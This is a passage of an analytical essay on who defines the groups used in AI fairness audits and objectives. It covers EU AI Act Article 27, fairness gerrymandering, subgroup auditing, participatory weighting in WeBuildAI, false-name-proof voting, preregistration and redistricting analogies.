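The EU AI Act's *Article 27* leaves it to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to identify the affected groups. Before they first use certain high-risk systems, some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Deployers must describe the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context, and the harms each is likely to face. They must send the results to a supervisory authority.

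This lets deployers name groups that no national list contains, such as loan applicants with no credit history. But a bank could also name "loan applicants" as its only group. In the six-person example, that would be like putting everyone in one group, whose average reward under policy X is 6. The article sets no minimum level of detail, so the organisation whose system is being assessed decides how finely to divide people.

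In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), amended the Act. It changed only two paragraphs of Article 27 and left the duty to name affected groups as it was. The original text (European Union, 2024) required the assessment to complement any data protection assessment the deployer had already made. Deployers may now refer to that earlier assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work, but a deployer could end up reusing groups chosen for studying privacy, which may not be the groups that fare differently under the system's decisions.

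The Omnibus also postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. As of December 2026, Article 27 has not yet required any deployer to name a group, and there is no evidence about how finely deployers will divide people.

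### Fairness gerrymandering

An audit can miss unequal treatment even if it tests every category on its list. The standard example comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). Half of a population is Black and half is White, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. A classifier accepts all the Black men and all the White women, and rejects everyone else.

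| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who tests race and sex separately can find perfect equality even when a system treats some combinations of race and sex unequally. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen without a developer intending to deceive anyone. In their experiments, standard training methods produced similar violations on real data.

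New York City's audit would reveal this classifier's disparities because it compares combinations of race and sex, but it would miss similar disparities that also depend on age. Suppose half of each of the four groups is under 40, and the classifier accepts only younger Black men, younger White women, older White men and older Black women. It accepts half of every combination of race and sex, so all the ratios in the city's audit would be 1.00, even though it accepts everyone in four of the eight groups defined by race, sex and age and no one in the other four.

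The same thing can happen with rewards. Suppose persons 1, 3 and 5 of the six are men and the others are women, while persons 1, 4 and 5 work at one site and the others at another. Under policy X, the average reward is 6 for men, for women and for the staff of each site. Grouping people by both gender and site gives {1,5}, {3}, {4} and {2,6}, with averages of 5, 8, 8 and 5. These averages show a gap but understate it, because persons 5 and 6 have only 2 each and are each grouped with somebody who has 8.

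### Testing many subgroups

Kearns and colleagues propose testing a rich class of subgroups instead of a short list. The class might contain every combination of protected attributes, or every group defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of attributes. It can't contain every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set it misclassified, and an auditor who could choose that set afterwards would fail every such system. "The people who get 2 under policy X" is also a group defined by its outcome. Auditors therefore need to define groups by people's attributes, without looking at the outcome.

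Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. In the table above, Black men score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. This measure avoids an arbitrary cutoff such as 2%, but it doesn't help very small groups much. In the city's first example, Native American and Alaska Native women score about 0.0004 and Black men about 0.0048. The women's rate is further below the average, but the men's shortfall counts more than eleven times as much because there are more of them.

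The number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 full combinations. The main obstacle for an auditor is finding the group with the largest violation without checking them all. Data is less of an obstacle, since the sample needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm must use labelled examples to find a simple rule that predicts the labels somewhat better than guessing, even if no simple rule fits them perfectly. An auditor has the same task, with the classifier's decisions as the labels. If the classifier accepts some group unusually often, membership in that group predicts acceptance. Conversely, a simple rule that predicts acceptance picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate.

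Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for very simple rules, so a fast method probably can't find a badly treated group every time there is one. In practice, ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit and train classifiers on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. They reached roughly equal false positive rates across all groups defined by a weighted score, with a tolerable loss of accuracy. But the theoretical result still limits what an audit can prove. Anyone with the data can check a reported violation by calculating two rates, but an audit that finds no violation may have missed one.

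Subgroup auditing also requires the auditor to choose which attributes to include and what kinds of rule may combine them. If the data don't record disability, any search over the other attributes may fail to show that disabled people do badly.

### From the test to the objective

A tested category can affect a system most simply by changing which finished version the developer can use. Suppose a developer maximises the plain average over the six people, with no groups. Policy X averages 6 and policy Y averages 4.5, so the developer prefers X. Suppose a regulator then requires the lowest group reward to be at least four fifths of the highest. If the regulator tests men against women, both groups average 6 and X passes. If it tests combinations of sex and site, the ratio is 5/8, or 0.625, so X fails and the developer has to use Y. The regulator's choice of groups determines which policy is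 used, even though the developer's objective contains no groups and never changes. Local Law 144 has no such pass mark, so its influence is weaker. It depends on employers who would rather not publish a poor ratio and can buy other software.

A developer can also respond to a poor result by retraining the system, for example with a penalty for the gap between the tested groups. The Digital Omnibus makes this easier in the EU. Its new Article 4a, in force since July 2026, lets developers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data would not be enough, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The article builds on an existing requirement that developers of high-risk systems look for bias in their data and correct it. This is the closest these legal texts come to the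 training objective, but they don't specify which groups it should contain or how to combine them.

Kearns and colleagues remove the delay between audit and retraining. They describe training as a game between two algorithms. One, the Auditor, looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the other, the Learner, looks for a classifier that is accurate but pays a penalty for the violations found so far. They repeat this many times, and the result is a random mixture of classifiers that comes close to satisfying the constraint for the whole class of subgroups. Here every group that the Auditor finds becomes part of what the Learner trains on. (Guarantees for all large groups can also be written into an objective based on rewards.)

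Convenience probably matters as much as any of this. Zhao and colleagues trained models on the categories that Pew's polls happened to contain. Similarly, a company that records sex and race for an audit already has those labels when it needs groups for a power mean.

But groups that work in a test may work badly in an objective. A pass mark applied to the combinations of sex and site rules out X. If the developer instead uses those combinations as the partition in a power mean with p = −1 and population weights, X scores 6 / (2/5 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 2/5), or about 5.71, and beats Y. The groups are fine enough to reveal a problem with X but too coarse to give persons 5 and 6 much extra weight. A developer who copies an audit's categories into the objective therefore can't assume that the objective will protect the people the audit protects.

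### Regulators or auditors

Regulators' main advantage is that they have public authority and apply the same list to everyone. A company that must use a prescribed list can't try ten and report the one it likes best. Results are also comparable between companies and from year to year. The procedure is also more open than a developer's. New York City held two public hearings and published two drafts before it adopted its rules. An open procedure doesn't guarantee a good list, however. The 2% exclusion appeared only in the final version, after comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups, among others.

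Official categories are coarse. "Asian" on the federal form covers people with origins from Pakistan to Japan. The categories are also national, so a list made for American employers captures few of the divisions that matter in India or Nigeria, where people may use the same language model. They also change slowly. OMB's 1997 standard lasted 27 years, and agencies have until 2029 to adopt its replacement.

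Recent events weaken the usual argument that slow change brings stability. *Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) describes how substantially the official measurement of race has changed since the first census in 1790, and in 2026 one federal body voted to stop collecting the categories that a city's law depends on. When a government stops recording a category, the differences between groups remain but become harder for outsiders to measure. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* raises the concern that Native Americans would lose rights and funding. They are also the smallest racial group in New York City's first example.

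Auditors can adapt more easily. They can test age in one system and language in another, or search for groups that nobody thought of. Their independence is limited, though. Under Local Law 144, the employer selects the auditor, according to Fisher Phillips' *Are You Compliant with NYC's New Rules for Using AI*. The rules disqualify anyone who helped develop the software, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But an employer can still choose an auditor who tests only the required categories.

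Auditors also depend on the data the audited company holds. In the city's example, the software vendor supplies it. The EU's new Article 4a forbids companies from passing on the sensitive data they process under it or letting other parties access it, so an outside auditor may have to rely on the company's own calculations.

Examining a model's reasons for its decisions probably does not remove the need for such data. Researchers have shown that developers can make a discriminatory model appear, under common explanation methods, to rely on acceptable factors. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

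Some of these weaknesses would matter less if regulators and auditors shared the work. A regulator could set a minimum list of groups to test, appoint the auditor and require companies to record the necessary data, while the auditor remained free to test further groups. Giving an auditor this freedom is less risky than giving it to a developer, because the auditor's extra tests leave the required results in place. When a developer changes how an objective divides people into groups, a badly-off group can disappear into a larger one. Some of the gaps found by the extra tests would be due to chance, especially in small groups, so the auditor would need to check them on new data before anyone retrained a system to remove them.

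## Participants who define or weight their own groups

The people whom an AI system affects could draw the groups themselves, instead of leaving it to developers, regulators or auditors. They often know which differences between them matter. Such a proposal can involve four powers, and a project can grant one without the others:

- choosing which existing group to join
- proposing a new group
- setting how much each group counts
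- approving or rejecting the partition as a whole

### Setting the weights in WeBuildAI

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let participants set the weights. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops, schools and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff choose which organisation receives each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days, each staff member on duty had to place more than 100 donations. The food was also unevenly distributed, with 20% of the recipient organisations receiving 70% of it. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the staff's workload and distribute donations more fairly.

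Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, so the researchers asked the people involved how to balance the two. They recruited 23 participants in four roles, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and time since the last donation. A program learned a scoring rule from the answers. Participants who stayed on could also write a rule by hand and choose whichever of the two rules represented them better.

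When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings by Borda score, which gives a recipient a point each time a model ranks it above another recipient. Staff choose from the twelve recipients with the highest totals.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether every role should have the same influence. All but one participant said no. On average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers adopted these averages and divided each role's votes evenly among its members.

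| Role | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model | Share with one vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 | 13% |
| recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 | 35% |
| volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 26% |
| donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 | 26% |

A staff member's model had about five times as many votes as a recipient organisation's and eight times as many as a donor's. Participants explained that the staff ran the operation and knew the whole system, while donors had no part in it once they had handed over the food.

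Staff's 46% average share of the votes came partly from other participants. Three of the fifteen people who completed every individual session were staff. Even if those three had given all the votes to their own role, the other twelve would still have had to give staff at least 32% on average. Donors also put their own role last.

Averaging people's proposed weights works less well if some people claim less for their own group than others do. Suppose the six people in the running example form the groups {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}, with p = −1. Policy Y wins if {5,6} has more than about 26% of the weight. If everyone claims all the weight for their own group, the average gives {5,6} a third, and Y wins. But if persons 5 and 6 propose an even split while the others claim everything, {5,6} gets a sixth, and X wins by 5.33 to 4.5.

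Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality between recipients with the Gini index, which is 0 if all receive the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index fell from 68 under the staff's decisions to 42 under the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the recipients' areas rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

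The researchers compared the algorithm with staff decisions and with random choice, but not with the same models given one vote each, so these good results don't show what the weights contributed. Participants in different roles broadly agreed that distance and need both mattered, but staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than the others did. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing this difference.

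The partition affected the algorithm only through the number of votes each person had. Adding up points works like a power mean with p = 1, so no one's ranking could be hidden by a group average.

The researchers, not the participants, chose the four roles, and they acknowledge that their own views may have influenced who counted as a stakeholder. The people who eat the food had no role of their own, and Lee and colleagues give two reasons. Earlier interviews suggested that these clients knew little about food rescue, because recipient organisations don't tell them where the food comes from, and so couldn't judge how it affected everyone involved. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Eight staff members from recipient organisations represented them instead, although one worked at an animal shelter.

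The practical reason for leaving clients out is strong. The argument that they lacked knowledge is weaker, because someone can have a view on whether poorer areas should come first without knowing how the charity finds drivers. Changing the weights could not fix the exclusion, because clients had no vote. Lee and colleagues planned to include them in a later version.

### Naming new groups

People who can name groups often choose ones that official lists leave out. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to assess a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The participants picked features from the data, such as age or job, marked which values of those features they wanted to protect, and chose or invented a fairness test. They then saw how the model performed on it.

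Thirteen of the 18 participants went beyond the legally protected categories. One protected applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the young. Others protected unskilled workers, or people with more than two dependants. Thirteen participants tried to imagine biases that other people might face, while five drew on their own disadvantages, such as being an immigrant. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, found a similar interest in unprotected features among 26 people.

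The participants in the 2026 study could define groups only by the 20 features in the dataset, so whoever compiled the data had already limited their choice. They also didn't have to agree with one another. They produced 47 separate criteria with overlapping groups, and nobody had to combine these into a single partition or train a model on it.

In some other recent projects, the organisers still choose the groups. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) recommends panels of about 30 people and lists the kinds of stakeholder to invite, from health professionals to patients and students. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes seven fixed categories, including regulators, industry and affected communities. Stakeholders in each category state which risks they consider most important, but a formula sets the category's weight, partly from scores for expertise and impact. *Secondary Stakeholders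 in AI* (2025) observes that work on participatory AI often focuses more on how people participate than on who does.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor the 2026 credit study asked participants to approve a partition as a whole. Such a vote would raise the same problem as in the Estates-General, where someone first had to decide how to count the votes. If approval had to be unanimous, anyone who benefits from the partition that applies when the vote fails could block the proposed one.

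### Splitting groups and opening accounts

When all groups have equal weight, a faction gains votes by registering as several groups. Suppose the four roles at the food charity split 100 votes equally, so that each had 25. Three of the six donors worked in school catering. If school and business donors registered as separate roles, each of the five roles would have 20 votes, and the donors would have 40 in total instead of 25.

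Lee and colleagues thought participants were unlikely to benefit from gaming the system, because each model influences many unpredictable decisions. This reasonably answers the worry that people will misstate their preferences to win a particular donation. It doesn't address splitting a group to gain votes, because extra votes help in every decision.

The other side can split too. In the six-person example with equal weights and p = −1, persons 1 to 4 can make X win by registering as three groups, but Y wins again if persons 5 and 6 then split into two groups. To do this, they must notice the first split and respond in time.

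Population weights remove the gain from dividing like-minded people into more groups, but a person can still gain by holding several accounts, because each account counts as a person. For example, if the groups start as the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, and person 1 opens two more accounts in the first pair and reports true rewards from both, X's score rises from 4 to 4.57 and X wins.

Fixed votes for each role, as at the food charity, offer some protection against people opening second accounts. A second account in the same role only takes votes from that person's colleagues, but one in another role would still give the person extra influence.

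### What false-name-proof rules can do

Researchers in economics and computer science have studied participants who use multiple accounts for more than twenty years. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reviews rules that are false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by taking part under several identities. The idea began with auctions. Suppose two items are for sale, and each bidder wants both or neither. Bob would pay $100 for the pair and Alice $80. In a standard auction for such cases, each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If both bid honestly, Bob wins the pair. But if Alice opens two accounts and bids $80 for one item from each, the accounts win and pay $20 apiece, since $20 plus the other account's $80 matches Bob's bid. Alice gets the pair for $40, although Bob values it more.

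Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always give the items to the people who value them most. The results for voting are worse. Majority rule between two alternatives fails because a voter can cast extra ballots until their preferred alternative wins. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, the best available rule chooses an alternative if everybody votes for it and otherwise flips a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1.

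*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) explains why so little is possible. It requires only that voters never gain by casting copies of their own ballot and never lose by voting.

1. Under the first requirement, adding a copy of a ballot can't produce a result that its owner prefers.
2. Under the second, it can't produce a result that its owner likes less, because whoever casts the copy has the same preferences.
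3. With strict preferences, the copy must therefore leave the result unchanged, so a vote of 100 to 1 has the same result as a vote of 1 to 1.
4. In a vote of 1 to 1, a rule that treats both voters and both alternatives alike cannot choose either alternative without a coin.

They prove that this impossibility holds generally for rules that don't use chance.

An exception arises when people vote on a list of items and their opinion of each item doesn't depend on which others are chosen. The group can adopt each item if at least one person wants it, or only if everyone does. Either rule resists manipulation through extra accounts, because the number of supporters doesn't matter. A developer could choose principles for an AI system this way, but a single participant could then impose any principle under the first rule or block any principle under the second.

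A rule that gives people no reason to lie about their preferences can still give them a reason to open extra accounts. One such rule picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it as their main example of a strategyproof way to align an AI system. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that people would open more accounts to improve their chance of being picked.

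These voting results concern rankings. An objective based on comparable rewards can resist duplicate accounts in another way, because maximin over individuals depends on which rewards occur and not on how many people have them. X's lowest reward stays at 2 however many accounts person 1 opens, provided they all report honestly. Person 1 could still make X win by falsely reporting a reward of 1 under Y, but that doesn't require a second account.

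### Costs, identity checks and similar groups

Opening extra accounts usually takes some effort, and a voting rule can use that to discourage people from voting more than once. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) gives such a rule for two alternatives. A win is worth 1 to each supporter, and each vote after the first reduces the voter's utility by c. If both alternatives have some support, the leader wins with probability 1/2 plus c times its lead, up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it's never worth casting. As the number of voters grows, the probability that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1.

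This result depends on people acting alone. If ten supporters share the cost of an extra vote, each pays only a tenth of it, so a rule that also resists coalitions has to make the outcome much less responsive to everyone's votes. With c = 0.15 and a vote of 5 to 2, the leader wins with probability 0.95 under the first rule but only about 0.66 under the coalition-proof rule. In a large population, if c = 0.1 and each voter favours a given alternative with a probability between one third and two thirds, the coalition-proof rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time.

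Identity checks are simpler. Conitzer and Yokoo show that an organiser doesn't have to check everybody. If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, verifying 41 of A's voters is enough to confirm that A won. If some of them don't respond, the organiser removes their votes and starts again. But identity checks don't prevent a group from splitting. If the school caterers register as a separate role, they will still pass the check because they are all real people.

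An organiser could instead reduce the weight of groups that resemble one another. Berriaud and Wangsutthitham (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, design such weights for online posts, so that near-copies gain only limited influence, however many there are. But people can agree without being copies, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that reports alone can't always distinguish duplicates from independent observations that happen to match. Among the six people, such weights could count persons 1 to 4 as little more than one person because they have the same rewards.

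### Joining a group to change its average

Population weights leave another incentive, and acting on it requires neither a false account nor a false reward. Start again from the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, with p = −1. Y wins by 4.5 to 4, but person 3 would get 8 under X and only 4.5 under Y. If person 3 joins persons 5 and 6, their group's average under X rises from 2 to 4, and X scores

6 / (2/8 + 1/8 + 3/4) ≈ 5.33.

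X wins, and the move also affects training. A small gain for person 5 used to count sixteen times as much as one for person 1. Now gains for persons 3 and 5 each count four times as much as a gain for person 1, so person 3 gets part of the priority that the objective gave to the badly off.

Maximin makes this harder but not impossible. One newcomer raises the lowest group's average only to 4, still below 4.5. If persons 3 and 4 both join, the average rises to 5 and X wins.

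At p = −1, X wins if even one group is mixed, so no partition under which Y wins is secure if anyone can join any group. False-name-proofness doesn't help, because it protects against people using several identities, and here everyone has only one.

An organiser could reasonably let people leave a group freely but require the existing members' consent before anyone joins. Joining a group can hide someone's low reward, whereas leaving to form a new one can't, because with population weights splitting a group never raises a policy's score. The consent rule would let persons 5 and 6 keep person 3 out. The drawbacks are that members might reject somebody who does belong, and that very small groups provide little data for estimating rewards.

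The organiser could also check membership against records such as income or employment. That would stop some opportunistic moves, but the organiser would again be deciding who belongs where. Records would also be of little use for groups based on how people see themselves, where self-definition matters most.

### Local knowledge and organised interests

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, defend participation partly because people have local and lived knowledge that designers lack. At the food charity, for example, staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives. Some did, but one volunteer's model gave travel time no more weight than the recipients' needs. An employee concluded that staff had probably been hearing from the volunteers who cared most about travel time. A developer who relied on the staff's account would have misunderstood the volunteers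 as a group.

Letting participants define their own groups also avoids assigning them to categories they would reject. Zhao and colleagues combined divorced, separated and widowed respondents into one group for a statistical reason, but a widow might not think a divorced person's answers should represent her views.

The case against self-definition is that some people can use it better than others. A trade association can register several groups within the rules and ask its members to switch between them. Strangers who share an interest can't coordinate this way, and Wagman and Conitzer's results show how much a coalition can gain by sharing costs.

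WeBuildAI provides only indirect evidence on this point, since its participants couldn't split or switch groups. Taking part required four or five sessions over a year, paid at $10 an hour. All three staff members completed the sessions, but only two of the six donors did. Lee and colleagues note that volunteers needed a car and free time, and that many clients had no regular access to email or a phone.

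Participants' choices may also have little effect on the finished system. Peter and Devlin reviewed several projects that collected public input for aligning language models, including Collective Constitutional AI, and found that participants were consulted but had no power over the final model. Anthropic later adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for. Peter and Devlin also report that paid annotators tend to follow what they think the requester expects. Participants asked to define groups might likewise propose the categories they believe the developer wants.

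## Fixing the groups in advance

Developers, regulators and participants can steer the result if they know which groups favour which policy. One defence is to fix the groups before anyone knows this. The developer writes down how to group people, gives a dated copy to an outsider such as an auditor, and only then finds out what people want.

A developer who has to name a single criterion in advance can't try five and report the one that makes policy Y win. In the earlier example, trying five raised Y's chance of winning from 20% to about 67%.

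### What to fix, and when

Besides listing the categories, the developer has to fix a rule for assigning each person to a group, the number of groups, their weights, how to treat people who fit no group, and the conditions for revising any of this. Choosing "population weights" still leaves open which population to use, because the annotators, the users and the general public may divide differently between the groups. The developer should also fix the value of p in advance.

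The treatment of people who fit no group can determine which option wins. Suppose the developer commits to three departments, {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, and then finds that person 6 has no department on record. With p = −1 and population weights, Y scores 4.5 and X scores as follows.

| What the developer does with person 6 | Groups | X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| creates a separate group | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}, {6} | 4 | Y |
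| adds person 6 to the first department | {1,2,6}, {3,4}, {5} | 4.8 | X |
| leaves person 6 out | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} | 5 | X |

A developer who had committed only to "departments" could pick any of these rows afterwards without breaking the commitment.

The developer could commit to the groups before collecting feedback, before fitting rewards to it, or before comparing policies. Only the earliest commitment gives much protection. Once people have compared responses, the developer can see from the raw choices that persons 5 and 6 prefer Y and the others prefer X, and so knows whom to separate. Once the rewards have been fitted, the developer can calculate a score for every partition, so committing then prevents only a last-minute change.

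Some decisions depend on the data, such as whether a group has enough members to estimate its average. The developer can set a rule for these in advance, for example that any group with fewer than 50 respondents joins the next one on a fixed list. Such a merger can still hide badly-off people, as merging {3,4} with {5,6} did, but nobody will have chosen it for that reason.

Groups that come from clustering people's answers don't exist until people have answered, so the developer can fix only the algorithm in advance, including its features, number of groups and starting point. The developer may still be able to steer the result. In the earlier example with two clusters, grouping people only by their rewards under one policy made that policy lose. A developer who expected the same pattern could commit to such a rule before seeing any rewards.

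### The record of preregistration

Scientists have used a similar defence for years. They preregister a study by filing a dated plan before analysing the data, so readers can check whether the results influenced the methods. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, examined how well this works for meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Of 1,403 psychology meta-analyses published in 2021, 382 (27%) had a plan that the researchers could find. They checked 23 decisions in 100 of these plans against the published articles.

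The median plan covered 13 of the 23 decisions. All 100 articles departed from their plans, if decisions the plan never mentioned count as departures. The median number of departures per article was nine, and the median number undisclosed was eight. Nearly all the plans specified which studies were eligible, yet 53 of the 100 articles departed from the plan on this point, and only about a quarter of those disclosed it. Only 51% of the plans covered missing data. For an AI developer, eligibility corresponds to who gets a say, and missing data to the people who fit no group.

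Other fields have similar problems. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) examined 300 psychology studies and found that they often departed from their preregistered plans without disclosing it. The rules for excluding data were among the main inconsistencies. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 papers on electrical activity in the brain fully followed their plans. *Prevalence of prospective registration and primary outcome discrepancies* found substantial discrepancies between the registered and published main outcomes in 24 of 69 medical trials that had been registered in advance.

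These figures don't show that the scientists cheated. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues didn't test whether the departures changed any conclusions, and they accept that some departures fix a bad plan.

The closest parallel to choosing stakeholder groups is subgroup analysis, in which researchers test whether a treatment works better for some kinds of patient. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 379 cancer trials. Trials that missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than trials that met it. The reviewers rated the credibility of 94 of the 101 claimed subgroup differences as low or very low. These results are consistent with some researchers looking for a favourable grouping after a disappointing result, although failed trials may also differ in other ways.

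A developer's commitment could be easier to enforce than a scientist's, because the membership rule can be a short program. An auditor can run it on the list of stakeholders to check that it produces the groups in the objective. Detail also seems to help, since van den Akker and colleagues found that more comprehensive templates typically led to plans that other people could carry out. But researchers could detect the departures in these studies because they had both the plan and the finished article, so an auditor would need equivalent access to the developer's records.

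### A blind draw favours X

Suppose the developer keeps the commitment perfectly, knows nothing about the six people, and draws the pairs by lot. The draw treats all six people alike, but it still favours policy X. Twelve of the fifteen possible pairings separate persons 5 and 6 and select X, so X is chosen four times in five.

In a larger population, X's advantage is almost certain. Suppose we randomly divide many thousands of people into groups of equal size. Two thirds of the people get a reward of 8 under X, and the rest get 2. The table shows the standard deviation of the group averages, which measures how far they typically lie from the overall average of 6, and X's approximate score at p = −1.

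| People per group | Standard deviation of group averages | X's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 5.86 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 5.99 |

Y, at 4.5, wins only when each person has their own group. Larger random groups hide more inequality because high and low rewards average out. A random pair sometimes consists of two badly-off people, but a random group of 100 nearly always contains roughly 33 people with 2 and 67 with 8, so every group averages near 6. The standard deviation of the group averages shrinks with the square root of the group size.

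A partition therefore isn't neutral just because the developer chose it without knowing the result. Committing to the groups in advance stops a developer from picking them to get a particular winner, but the developer still needs some other reason to think the groups are good.

### What an early definer can foresee

Developers usually have more information about people than a lottery uses. They may have jobs, ages or countries on file before asking for feedback, and these traits partly predict preferences. In Gordon and colleagues' jury experiments, for instance, annotators' demographics modestly improved predictions of how they would rate a comment.

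A developer who knows only roughly who will be badly off can separate those people more reliably than group them together. Suppose persons 1 to 3 work days and persons 4 to 6 work nights, and the developer expects X to serve two of the night workers badly but doesn't know which two. A developer who wants X to win can commit to pairing each day worker with a night worker. The two badly-off people then cannot share a pair, so X is certain to win. A developer who wants Y to win can put two night workers together, but has only a one in three chance of choosing the right two.

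The mixing rule would also sound fair, since every pair reflects the whole workforce. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) gives an example of the same problem in electoral maps. A rule that doesn't mention party, such as maximizing the number of competitive districts, can still introduce a partisan bias.

But even people with good data and a strong motive have limited foresight. American states normally redraw their congressional districts every ten years, after the census. In 2025 Texas redrew its districts early, at President Trump's urging, to try to win Republicans up to five more seats, and California responded with a map intended to win Democrats five, according to PBS's *The latest congressional redistricting changes and what to know*. After the November 2026 elections, Gotta (2026), in *How Proposition 50 succeeded while Republican gerrymandering failed*, reported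 that California's map had delivered gains for Democrats, but that similar gains for Republicans had not materialised in Republican-led states.

A developer who guesses from a few demographic traits would probably predict less well than these mapmakers, but one who has feedback from last year's model could predict much better, even before collecting any for this year's. "In advance" should therefore mean before the developer has feedback from these people on similar questions, which will be hard to arrange for any system after its first version.

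### When people or uses change

The early redistricting also shows how a commitment can fail when those bound by it may reopen it. By late April 2026 seven states had new maps for that year's elections, according to Ballotpedia's *Virginia the seventh state to redraw congressional district boundaries*. Ohio had to redraw by law and Utah because of a lawsuit, but the other five chose to. They could give reasons. Supporters of Virginia's change presented it as a temporary, emergency response to Republican maps elsewhere, as Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Redistricting Vote Boosts House Democrats’ Majority Bid* reports. California's Proposition 50 was a temporary measure as well, according to Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?*

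Developers often have better reasons to revise a partition. New people start using the system, others change jobs, and the system takes on new tasks. Suppose the developer has committed to the packed pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, and a later version of the system could follow policy W, which gives persons 2 and 3 a reward of 2 and everybody else 8. W scores 4 without groups, the same as X, but it scores 5.71 with the packed pairs and beats Y, because the two badly-off people are in different pairs. A partition that protects people under the policies known today may not protect them under a new one.

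The commitment can also fail without anyone revising the rule. If the rule is "group people by department" and persons 4 and 5 swap jobs, the pairs become {1,2}, {3,5} and {4,6}, and X wins. The developer could prevent this by fixing a list of names instead of a rule, but the list would go out of date and omit newcomers.

Allowing revisions gives the developer back much of the power that the commitment removed. Suppose the developer draws the pairs by lot and may redraw once after seeing the winner. A developer who wants X would redraw only if Y won, raising the chance of X from 80% to 96%. A developer who wants Y could use the same option to raise the chance of Y from 20% to 36%. Neither draw is rigged, so the advantage comes entirely from choosing whether to redraw.

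It would be safer to allow revisions to the groups only on fixed dates, or after an event unrelated to the winner, such as a fifth of the stakeholders changing department. A revision should apply only to the next version of the system, and someone other than the developer should decide what counts as an emergency.

### Independent commissions

One can also divide the job of drawing the groups among people with opposing interests, instead of keeping the person who draws them ignorant. Electoral reformers have tried this with independent redistricting commissions. California's commission has 14 members, chosen partly by application and partly by lottery, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who draws legislative district lines, and how often do they change?* Five are aligned with the Democrats, five with the Republicans and four with neither. Voters created the commission in 2008 to draw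 state districts and added congressional districts in 2010, although Proposition 50 later temporarily set aside its congressional map.

Such commissions have a mixed record. *A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering* (Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca, 2023) reports that the commissions in Colorado and Michigan drew maps with little partisan bias after the 2020 census. New York's commission failed to produce a map, and a court found that the legislature's replacement was a partisan gerrymander. Virginia's commission had equal numbers from each party and could not agree. Utah's legislators changed the law so they could bypass their commission. When a commission has a tie-breaking member, that member often sides with one party, which then gets the map it wants.

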